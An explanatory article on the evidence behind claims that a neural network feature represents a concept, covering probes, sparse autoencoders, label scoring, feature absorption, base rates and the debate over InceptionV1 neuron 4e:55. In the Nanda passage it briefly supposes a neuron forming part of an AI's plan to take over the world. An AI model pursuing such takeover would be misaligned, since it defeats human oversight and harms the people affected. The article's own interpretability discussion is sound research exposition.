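# How certain we can be about what a neural network feature represents

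## What it means to say that a feature represents a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Inspecting the weights one by one reveals almost nothing about how the network arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers instead study the quantities that the network computes between input and output, and they often conclude that one of these quantities represents something, such as the language of a text or the mood of a review. How far to trust such a conclusion depends on what the researchers are claiming, and they use the same few words for claims of very different strength.

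Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the final list determines the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally while it processes an input. A neuron is one position in such a list. A list of 4,000 numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space has one coefficient for each neuron. How strongly an input activates the direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its coefficient. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and their coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, the direction's activation is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

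Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. If two concepts each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. In superposition, by contrast, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular.

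A feature is a neuron or direction that someone proposes as a representation of some content. A concept is that content, named in human words. A label is the short description that a person or another model gives the feature.

To find a feature for a concept chosen in advance, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations. They might collect a thousand reviews, mark each as favourable or not, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. Those weights are a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, without marked examples, to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Each entry, or latent, is a candidate feature, and somebody still has to label it, usually after looking at the inputs that activate it.

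Researchers use other tools to test what a candidate feature does. In an intervention, the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and observes what changes. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, steering adds or strengthens it, and patching swaps in the value that the same activation had on a different input. Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output or to a feature's activation, without changing the run. With any of these tools, a careful researcher also tries the method on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed structure, such as the same network with random weights. If the method finds the concept there too, it has not shown that training put the concept into the original network.

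Suppose a language model reads film reviews and judges whether each one is favourable. A researcher picks a direction in one of its middle layers, sees that activations along it are high for praise and low for complaints, and says that the direction represents positive sentiment.

### Carrier and content

When we say that a direction represents positive sentiment, the direction is part of the network, whereas positive sentiment is a property of reviews. Philosophers of mind call the thing that represents the vehicle and what it represents the content. Iwan Williams, in the 2024 essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, argues that interpretability researchers have let the word "feature" cover both. Olah and colleagues used it for parts of the network when they wrote in 2020 that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", but for parts of dogs when they described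 neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads". Elhage and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on superposition, mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but elsewhere called features directions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question of what a model represents from the question of which part of the model does the representing. The claim that a particular direction represents sentiment can be wrong on either question. The model may well track sentiment, but along another direction. Or it may use that direction to represent something else, such as whether the reviewer recommends the film or whether the text contains words of praise. These properties occur together in ordinary reviews, so a researcher can know the direction precisely and still give it the wrong label.

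People have long disagreed about what makes one label for a feature right and the others wrong. Williams and colleagues list the candidates: the feature's relation to inputs, its effect on outputs, the training examples that shaped it, and its relation to other features. A researcher who labels a feature after reading the inputs that activate it has chosen the first of these, probably without noticing.

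### Harding's three conditions

In everyday machine learning usage, any intermediate activation counts as a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word in a stronger sense, in which a representation helps explain what a system does. On her account, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the activation can misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). She means these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

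Information has a standard measure. Write Z for the sentiment of a review and h for the activation. The mutual information between them is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about sentiment before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If half the reviews are favourable, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's expected loss, in bits, can never fall below H(Z | h). So a probe that sees only the activation along the sentiment direction, and has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, shows that the direction carries at least 0.8 bits about sentiment.

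Carrying information about something is a weak condition for representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a street map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printing factory had in stock, but nobody thinks the map represents the ink. The sentiment direction likewise carries information about anything that correlates with sentiment, perhaps the length of the review.

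Use asks for a counterfactual. Reduce the information about sentiment, leave everything else in the activation as it was, and the model's verdicts should get worse. Both halves of that instruction are hard to carry out. Nobody knows how the later layers read sentiment, so nobody knows directly what would hide it from them. Harding lets probes stand in for the later layers. Among the probes that succeed at predicting sentiment and could plausibly resemble what those layers do, the intervention a must make every probe g less certain:

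$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).$$

To check that the rest of the activation is preserved, she requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after.

Harding uses an example to show why this second check matters. A model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If this difference disappears when a researcher erases the information about singular and plural, the model may have been using that information, or the difference may have disappeared only because the edit also damaged the model's analysis of the sentence's structure. An edit to the sentiment direction would mislead in the same way if it also disrupted the handling of "not". Harding concedes that nobody can check every other property. When every attempt to separate two properties fails, she is willing to say that there may be no fact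 about which of them the activation represents.

Misrepresentation requires that the activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the concept. Suppose the activation along the direction is high for the review "Two hours of pure joy, if you enjoy watching paint dry," and the model answers "favourable". Harding's test is to move the activation towards the true value, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the direction was misrepresenting the review. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead try to cause an error by patching in the activation from a favourable review and seeing whether the model predictably misclassifies another kind of review as favourable.

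A feature can represent a concept only if it can also misrepresent it. Otherwise, a sentiment direction that runs high on sarcastic praise would simply represent "praise or sarcastic praise" and would never be wrong. Calling the sarcastic case a mistake requires a standard, which the activations do not supply. *Use and usability* (2026) makes this point with a visual system that responds both to faces and to things that look like faces. The second response is an error only if we assume that faces are what matters to the organism. For the sentiment direction, the standard comes from the task of judging reviews, so a claim about what the direction represents is incomplete without naming that task.

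*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small example, in which one internal variable tracks whether two faces show the same expression. When that part of the network treats two different inputs as the same and the output is wrong, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them, and the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong output.

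Yetman drops this condition because behaviour can fail when a representation is accurate and succeed when it contains errors. For example, a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round fails reliably, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly can succeed by keeping to them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the condition as redundant, though only for the narrower question of whether a model has beliefs. Yetman's examples show a weakness in Harding's test. If the later layers use the sentiment direction wrongly, correcting the activation could make the answer worse, and the test would miss a real misrepresentation. The examples are a weaker objection to the condition itself, which makes the distinction a label needs between "positive sentiment" and "whatever makes this direction run high".

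Yetman's second objection is that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help its owner get between any two points in the city. On Harding's terms, evidence from film reviews alone supports only a claim about film reviews. The sentence "this direction represents positive sentiment" doesn't mention that limit, so a reader will expect it to hold for angry emails as well.

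### Six claims of different strength

Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim that a study might make.

| Claim | In plain words | What would have to be true of the sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some statistical trace of the concept. | Guesses about a review's sentiment improve once the guesser can see the direction's activation. |
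| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the concept to a stated accuracy. | A linear probe, for instance, recovers sentiment from it and leaves at most 5% of the variance unexplained. |
| Identification | The researcher has recovered the very directions along which the network stores its concepts, apart from their order, sign and scale. | The network stores sentiment along this direction, and not along a neighbour of it. |
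| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations. | A rebuilt activation, with this direction among its ingredients, leaves the verdicts as they were. |
| Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. | Ablating it makes verdicts on good reviews less favourable, and the change runs through the later components that supposedly read sentiment. |
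| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals that nobody used in building it. | The researcher can foretell how later activations and the verdict on "not bad at all" will change when the direction's sign flips. |

Shi and colleagues warn that the levels, despite their order, are commitments to different kinds of evidence and do not form a general chain of implications. Gathering more evidence for one level therefore does not by itself establish the next. For example, ten thousand more reviews might raise the sentiment probe's accuracy from 95% to 99%. That would strengthen the case for accessibility but not for causal deployment, because nobody has intervened on the network.

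A concept can be accessible to a probe without the probe identifying the direction along which the network stores it. Suppose the network stores sentiment along the direction (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. A sentiment probe has to ignore formality, so training will take it to (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to formality. The probe reads sentiment perfectly, but its direction is 37 degrees away from the one along which the network stores sentiment. More data will not reduce this angle, because the probe already reads sentiment as well as possible. A researcher who steers along the probe's direction raises sentiment and lowers formality at the same time.

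Negative results need the same care, because when a linear probe does badly, that shows only that linear decoding does badly, and the concept may still be there. Shi and colleagues analyze a single dimension that holds two rare concepts, say French text and mentions of a dog, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. The two cancel when both occur, but otherwise a simple nonlinear decoder can tell them apart by sign. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, that decoder leaves only about 5% of the variance in each concept unexplained. The best linear decoder leaves half unexplained, however rare the concepts are.

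Functional substitution is a claim about a whole dictionary of directions, so it cannot be true of a single direction. It also does not establish how the network computes, because a reconstruction can preserve the outputs without reproducing the original computation. Identification does not establish that the network uses the direction. For example, the network may store sentiment along exactly the proposed direction but never use it when judging a review.

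None of the six levels guarantees that the label is correct. Identification recovers directions from activations alone, so the directions come without labels. A direction that carries "the reviewer recommends this film" could pass an ablation test on ordinary reviews just as well as one that carries positive sentiment. Identifiability is the question of which rival descriptions a given experiment can rule out.

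### The strong feature hypothesis

All of this presupposes that networks contain features to be found. The usual form of the assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of one property of the input x:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j.$$

Here ρ_j(x) might be how positive the review is, and w_j the direction that represents it. A modest version of the hypothesis applies only to some list of properties and leaves open how the rest of the network works. The strong feature hypothesis is that the entire network computes with such directions and that each has a single meaning a person could name. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

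The strong version combines two ideas, and one could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, even if some of them stand for nothing a person would recognise in the input or the output. Ordinary programs have variables like that, such as a counter for how many times a loop has run. The counter makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

The main objection is that a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may explicitly represent the board, but it must also use that representation to choose a move. If using one explicit representation always required another, the regress would never end, so some of the machinery must simply respond in the right way. A language model might likewise classify reviews through hundreds of small associations between phrases and verdicts, with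 no internal quantity that represents sentiment. A probe could still detect sentiment by adding up those associations itself, and the researcher would report a direction that the model never uses in its computation.

Williams and colleagues dispute the belief that each network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations more or less finely, an effect known as feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have one latent for praise, while a larger one has separate latents for praise of films and praise of restaurants. Many researchers treat this as a defect to overcome in the search for the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists do not ask whether the cell or the organ is the real unit of the body, and that decompositions should be judged by how well they serve purposes such as prediction and control. If they are right,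 "this direction represents positive sentiment" can be a good description at one level of detail and a poor one at another, though it can still be plainly false at both.

The tools' results cannot confirm the hypothesis on their own either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has accepted that features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and that they lie along directions. An SAE will also return a dictionary of directions for a network that works by hundreds of small associations. The claim about sentiment does not need the strong hypothesis, since it concerns one direction and one concept. But researchers assume the strong hypothesis without testing it if they find no latent for sarcasm in the dictionary and conclude that the model cannot detect sarcasm.

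## Evidence from the inputs that activate a feature

Most labels start from a list of examples. To find out what a direction represents, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, records how strongly the direction activates on each token (a word or piece of a word), and reads the passages where it activates most. If the top twenty are all favorable film reviews, "positive sentiment" is the obvious label. The method needs no prior theory about the feature and works on any neuron or latent, so researchers usually use it first, and often it is the only method they use.

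### Writing and scoring labels

Modern dictionaries of directions are too large for people to read examples for every feature. Sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that studies with manual inspection often cover about a hundred latents. Researchers therefore give most of the work to language models. An explainer model receives the passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. If the feature activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label should be something like "mathematics". If it activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label should mention misspellings.

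A second model, the scorer, then tests the label on text that the explainer was not given. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI popularized this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 then received only the label and some new text, and predicted token by token how strongly the neuron would activate. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations. Another scoring method, which takes less compute, shows the scorer a mixture of passages and asks it to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

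According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short labels explained more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.7%).

A low score can mean either that the feature responds to inputs with no common pattern, in which case no label will do well, or that the explainer missed the pattern. Kim and colleagues separate cases where the explainer misses something on the surface of the text, such as a shared word ending, from cases where it misses the topic or tone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) add in *NeuronScope* that explainers that write a label in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several distinct concepts.

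High scores are also hard to interpret, because one language model is scoring labels written by another and the two may share blind spots. Researchers have even obtained high label scores for latents of networks with random weights. Kim and colleagues use three explainers and three scoring methods, treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability, and then ask a person to inspect the doubtful cases. They acknowledge that the explainers might agree because they share a bias. Nobody knows the correct labels for the latents of a real language model, so agreement is the best substitute available at this scale.

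Even a perfect score would only show how the feature relates to its inputs. In Harding's terms, that is evidence for Information but not for Use.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, shows how much the interpretation of a feature can depend on the person reading the examples. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

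Olah and colleagues concluded that the different things that activate neuron 4e:55 have no "subtle shared feature". Their evidence came from synthetic images. As *Feature Visualization* explains, a researcher can start from random noise and use the network's derivatives to alter the image, step by step, until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation. For 4e:55, this process produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

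A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one with a single meaning is monosemantic. The neuron 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* told beginners that, as far as anyone could tell, two unrelated features had happened to end up on the same neuron. The usual explanation was superposition. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, researchers face 25 possible connections that they cannot consider individually. Much of the later enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from the hope of replacing such neurons with more monosemantic units.

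On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he withdrew the interpretation he had helped make famous. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his account of how he changed his mind. He had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times, but this time he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

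It is easy to guess what a set of inputs has in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of them made in Italy. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated inputs may share a hidden property, but it also shows how easily a clever reader can find one. Someone who knows enough about trade could probably find a link between goods on a random list. The Italian label becomes credible only if it predicts new cases, for instance that the neuron also responds to accordions from Castelfidardo but not to shotguns from Birmingham.

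Cammarata did have new cases. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces excite the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The corner of a pool table is good evidence because nobody who expected the neuron to respond to cats and cars would have predicted it. The dobermann's face also helps because it has fur, eyes and a muzzle, so a neuron that responded to animal faces in general should have fired.

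These results favour the V shape over an arbitrary list, but they don't show that the neuron responds only to that shape. The optimised images contained eyes and whiskers, which is hard to explain if only the outline matters. Cat legs, which were on the original list, are also a less obvious V than a cat's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This more modest claim fits the optimised images better. A researcher could test how much the outline contributes by comparing the neuron's activations for bare Vs on a blank background with those for cats and cars, and by showing the network cats and cars from angles at which the V disappears.

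### From one neuron to most neurons

Cammarata's larger claim is that 4e:55 is typical. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He expected this one to be an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also gave "pr".

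For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba. The audit counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He also re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL with modern tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of them, compared with 1.7% in the 2023 project.

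Sampling error can't account for that difference, since with 500 neurons it is about four percentage points either way. The network is also the same, so the difference must come from the tools or the standard, and both have changed. The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which a short label captured more than half of the variance in activation, while the 70% is the share that Cammarata judges to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if its main meaning accounts for its strong activations and its offshoots for much of the remaining variance. thezvi warns against treating the 1.7% and 90% figures as directly comparable, and they also come from different models. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a difference, because a neuron whose activation went up for cats and down for cars would have two meanings, but each of its poles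 would have one.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world, and nobody could tell that from a list of pointed objects. Head Topics reports that he also argues a full understanding must explain how neurons connect to form circuits. The audit has not been peer reviewed, and its technical companion paper was not yet out at the time of the essay.

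Nanda's complaint about the definition seems right. Cammarata proposes that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network uses them in similar ways. That may be a good way to think about neurons, but it makes the 90% figure partly a result of how he counts, so the figure isn't independent evidence that neurons are clean.

### What counts as one meaning

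Some of this dispute is about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic, and argues that the same unit can meet one and fail another, as 4e:55 does.

| Criterion | How neuron 4e:55 fares |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs. | It fails if we sort images by the objects in them, and does much better if we sort them by outline. |
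| It reliably detects a particular concept. | A few pool tables and flames are encouraging, but reliability requires a hit rate over many V shapes. |
| Its behaviour has a short description. | "V shape" is short. So is "cats and car fronts", which covers fewer of the known cases. |
| It plays a single causal role. | This depends on whether later neurons use its response to cats in the same way as its response to cars. |
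| It cannot be split into smaller components. | Cat-like Vs and car-like Vs are obvious candidates for a split. |

The paper argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic. The unit must match one variable that causally affects what the model computes, and splitting the unit must not give a better explanation at the level of detail the researcher has chosen. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

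On this view, the images that excite 4e:55 cannot settle the disagreement between the 2020 and 2026 readings, though both rest mainly on them. The answer depends on how later neurons use the signal. If they use it only to mean "something pointed here", and rely on other neurons to tell a cat from a car, the V shape is a single variable. If a later cat detector and a later car detector each depend on a different part of its range, there are two variables. Cammarata's picture of neurons has moved in this direction. He now thinks of a neuron as a gate, and would rather ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out" than whether it is monosemantic. Claims about what a neuron lets through are causal, so grids of images cannot establish them.

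The condition about splitting helps explain Nanda's objection. Listing "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" separately would predict the "iy" neuron's behaviour better than listing "iy" alone. The neuron therefore has several meanings at a fine level of detail, but one meaning with offshoots at a coarse level. This is how Cammarata can report a single job and Nanda can see polysemanticity even if they agree on all of the neuron's activations.

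Even a perfect label for every neuron would miss some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors that could not be seen by inspecting one neuron at a time. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features of this kind. This result is evidence against the idea that a network's neurons are always its natural building blocks, although it is compatible with most of them having one main function.

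### Labels that depend on the collection of text

Researchers can only read examples from the text or images they have, which can mislead them about what a feature represents. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated individual neurons. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often shared a pattern clear enough to label, but its top sentences in another collection shared a different pattern. The same was true of directions that combined many neurons.

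"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that the sentences furthest along a direction in BERT's activation space can suggest one concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another. The paper attributes this partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows, and partly to the geometry of the activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction are likely to resemble one another even if the direction as a whole doesn't represent a simple concept. Which group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction depends on what the collection contains.

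The usual score does not detect this problem if the unseen text comes from the same collection as the examples. A label for the sentiment direction could predict activations on a thousand new film reviews and still fail on legal contracts. Scoring the label on a second, dissimilar collection is an easy way to check for this. The cat-and-car neuron may be a mild case of the same problem. In a set of images with many cats and cars and few pool tables, a neuron that detects a V shape would seem to detect cats and cars.

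### Weak activations

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly are by definition unusual. A feature that activates strongly on a handful of passages may activate weakly on thousands of others, which a reader who looks only at the top examples will not see. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a feature that researchers had labelled "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

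A score based on variance can miss this, because large activations dominate it. Consider a neuron whose activation is 10 on one token in a thousand, always a mention of God, and 0.5 on a fifth of all other tokens, for reasons nobody has discovered. A scorer that knows only about God can predict 10 for those tokens and 0.1, the average, for the rest. The variance it captures is

$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times (10 - 0.1)^2 \approx 0.098,$$

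out of a total of about 0.138. So the label "God" captures 71% of the variance, a result that would have put the neuron comfortably among the best 1.7% in GPT-2 XL. Yet only about one in 200 of the tokens that activate the neuron is a mention of God.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), applied a stricter test to the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They read each label as the claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text, so exceptions of either kind counted as errors. Even the labels with the best automatic scores had high error rates.

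The "all and only" standard may be too strict if later layers ignore weak activations, but whether they do has to be checked for each feature. Cammarata's position allows that neurons may make some use of weak activations alongside their main function, which is a reason to examine them. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, offers a good model. It classified examples at many levels of activation and found that the weak activations came from edges and angles, which resemble curves and would be expected to activate the network's curve-detection method a little. It concluded that any second function the neurons had would need to be rare.

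### Gaps and duplicates in a dictionary

Inputs on which a feature fails to activate are easy to overlook because they never appear in a list of activating examples. Chanin and colleagues found a systematic cause of these failures in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied latents that appear to detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. A latent might activate on almost every word beginning with S but not on an ordinary word such as "short", where a latent specific to that word activates instead.

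The cause is the pressure to use few latents at a time. Suppose the network's activation for "short" is the sum of a direction for "starts with S", written d_S, and a direction for everything else about the word, written d_short. An honest dictionary would rebuild it from two latents:

$$h = d_S + d_{short}.$$

But every occurrence of "short" starts with S. If the specific latent's direction becomes d_S + d_short, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, and the general latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one fewer latent, which training rewards. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it can happen wherever one concept always implies another.

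The label "starts with S" is misleading, but a reader cannot tell this from the examples that activate the latent, because they all start with S. Someone who used the latent to find every such word would miss "short" without knowing it, and might conclude that the network had not represented its first letter. That information is present in the other latent's direction. Such gaps would be much harder to find for a concept like deception, where nobody has an independent list of correct answers.

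Dictionaries can also contain several features that fit the same label. Feature splitting can be harmless, since separate latents for praise of films and praise of restaurants can each have an accurate label. But Kim and colleagues describe a case they call incoherent splitting, in which two latents each activate on some mathematical terms, with no discernible pattern in which terms activate which latent. An explainer given examples from either latent will label it "mathematics", and the label will fit those examples.

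Scoring each latent separately therefore fails to detect the problem. *DECODE* shows pairs of similar latents side by side so that a person can judge whether the distinction between them is meaningful. Kim and colleagues tried it with three experts on a dictionary of 16,384 latents. This comparison has to come before any check on the labels, because a label can accurately describe a latent that covers only an arbitrary fragment of a concept. It also affects how a researcher can use the label. If a researcher ablated one "mathematics" latent but left the other in place, seeing no change in the model's algebra would show very little.

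### How rare concepts distort the score

Many scoring tests use a balanced set of passages, half with the concept and half without. This is convenient when the concept is rare, but it changes the meaning of the result. Let p be the proportion of tokens on which the concept occurs, t the proportion of those on which the feature fires, and f the proportion of the remaining tokens on which it fires anyway. When the feature fires, the probability that the concept is present is

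$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{firing}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

If a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a feature fires on 90% of those tokens and on 0.5% of the rest, the feature's label will look excellent in a balanced test. Half the tokens in such a test contain the concept, so the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.005), or 99%.

In a million tokens of natural text, however, the concept occurs 1,000 times, and the feature fires on 900 of those occurrences. It also fires on 4,995 of the other 999,000 tokens, so only 900 of its 5,895 firings, about 15%, are correct. The feature is the same in both calculations, but the balanced test contains far too few tokens without the concept, which cause most of its errors.

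A small test is likely to miss those errors. If we check one token in each of 100 passages that lack the concept, there is a 61% chance that the feature fires on none of those tokens. For 90% of its firings in natural text to be correct, the feature would have to fire on about 0.01% of tokens without the concept, one-fiftieth of its current rate.

Whether 15% is too low depends on the claim. A firing raises the probability of the concept from 0.1% to 15%, which is useful information that a network could combine with other evidence. But someone who used the label to say what the feature had detected would be wrong 85% of the time. Sometimes the label is accurate at a higher threshold. If strong activations occur on 40% of the concept's occurrences and only 0.01% of other tokens, the concept is present in 80% of them. The label would then fairly describe strong activations, and the researcher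 ought to say so instead of applying it to the feature without qualification.

### Testing labels on generated inputs

Researchers can create rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a collection. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, a method for labelling neurons, chooses informative activating examples, proposes a concept, and then checks whether new inputs generated from that concept activate the neuron. If the label came from an accident of the original examples, the new inputs should fail to activate it. Natural language autoencoders apply a related check to a whole activation by testing whether a second model can rebuild it from a verbal description.

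Generating examples of a labelled concept can show that a feature responds to that concept, but not that it responds to nothing else. Generated cat faces would presumably activate neuron 4e:55, so the label "cat faces" would pass, even though the neuron also fires for cars, flames and pool tables. Finding out what else activates a feature requires generating inputs that lack the concept, and the most useful ones closely resemble it. These would include U shapes for a V-shape label, and might include a negative review full of words like "joy" and "brilliant" for positive sentiment.

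Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with both synthetic and natural images. They rendered curves with varying orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and the neurons fired only near the expected orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. They also rotated natural images that activated one detector. That detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started, and together the detectors covered every orientation. These tests confirmed many precise predictions based on the label "curve detector", including predictions about when a neuron would not fire.

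"Curve Detectors" does not claim to have excluded every alternative. Some quite different stimulus might excite a curve detector, and researchers can't generate near misses for a concept that has not occurred to them. The paper concludes that any such stimulus must be rare or must cause weaker activations. To support this, the researchers also looked at evidence other than inputs. They read the weights that build the detectors and checked that the later neurons that use them respond to things with curves, such as circles and spirals.

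## Evidence from probes that decode a concept

Researchers who have a concept in mind can train a probe to detect it, instead of looking for a feature whose examples seem to match. They don't have to guess a label afterwards. But the probe may still detect something other than the chosen concept, or something the network never uses.

### How a linear probe works

To probe for positive sentiment, a researcher might run a language model over 2,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, and save the activation h that one layer produces at the last token of each review. A linear probe converts that activation into a probability:

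$$P(\text{favourable} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the right answers on, say, 1,500 of the reviews, while the language model stays fixed. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. If the concept has more than two values, as part of speech does, the probe has a separate list of weights for each value.

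The researcher then tests the probe on the other 500 reviews. Many studies report the AUROC (area under the ROC curve) instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen favourable review higher than a randomly chosen unfavourable one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

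If the sentiment probe is right on 95% of the test reviews, a linear classifier can read sentiment from this layer for reviews like these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that when a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, its success supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. In Shi and colleagues' scheme, such results are evidence for accessibility.

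### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe with enough training data can learn almost any task, as long as the activations still contain the input. For example, even if a network did nothing with grammar, a probe could recognise each word from its activation and memorise the word's usual part of speech. Its accuracy would then come mostly from what the probe learned in training rather than from the network.

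Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. English grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

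$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

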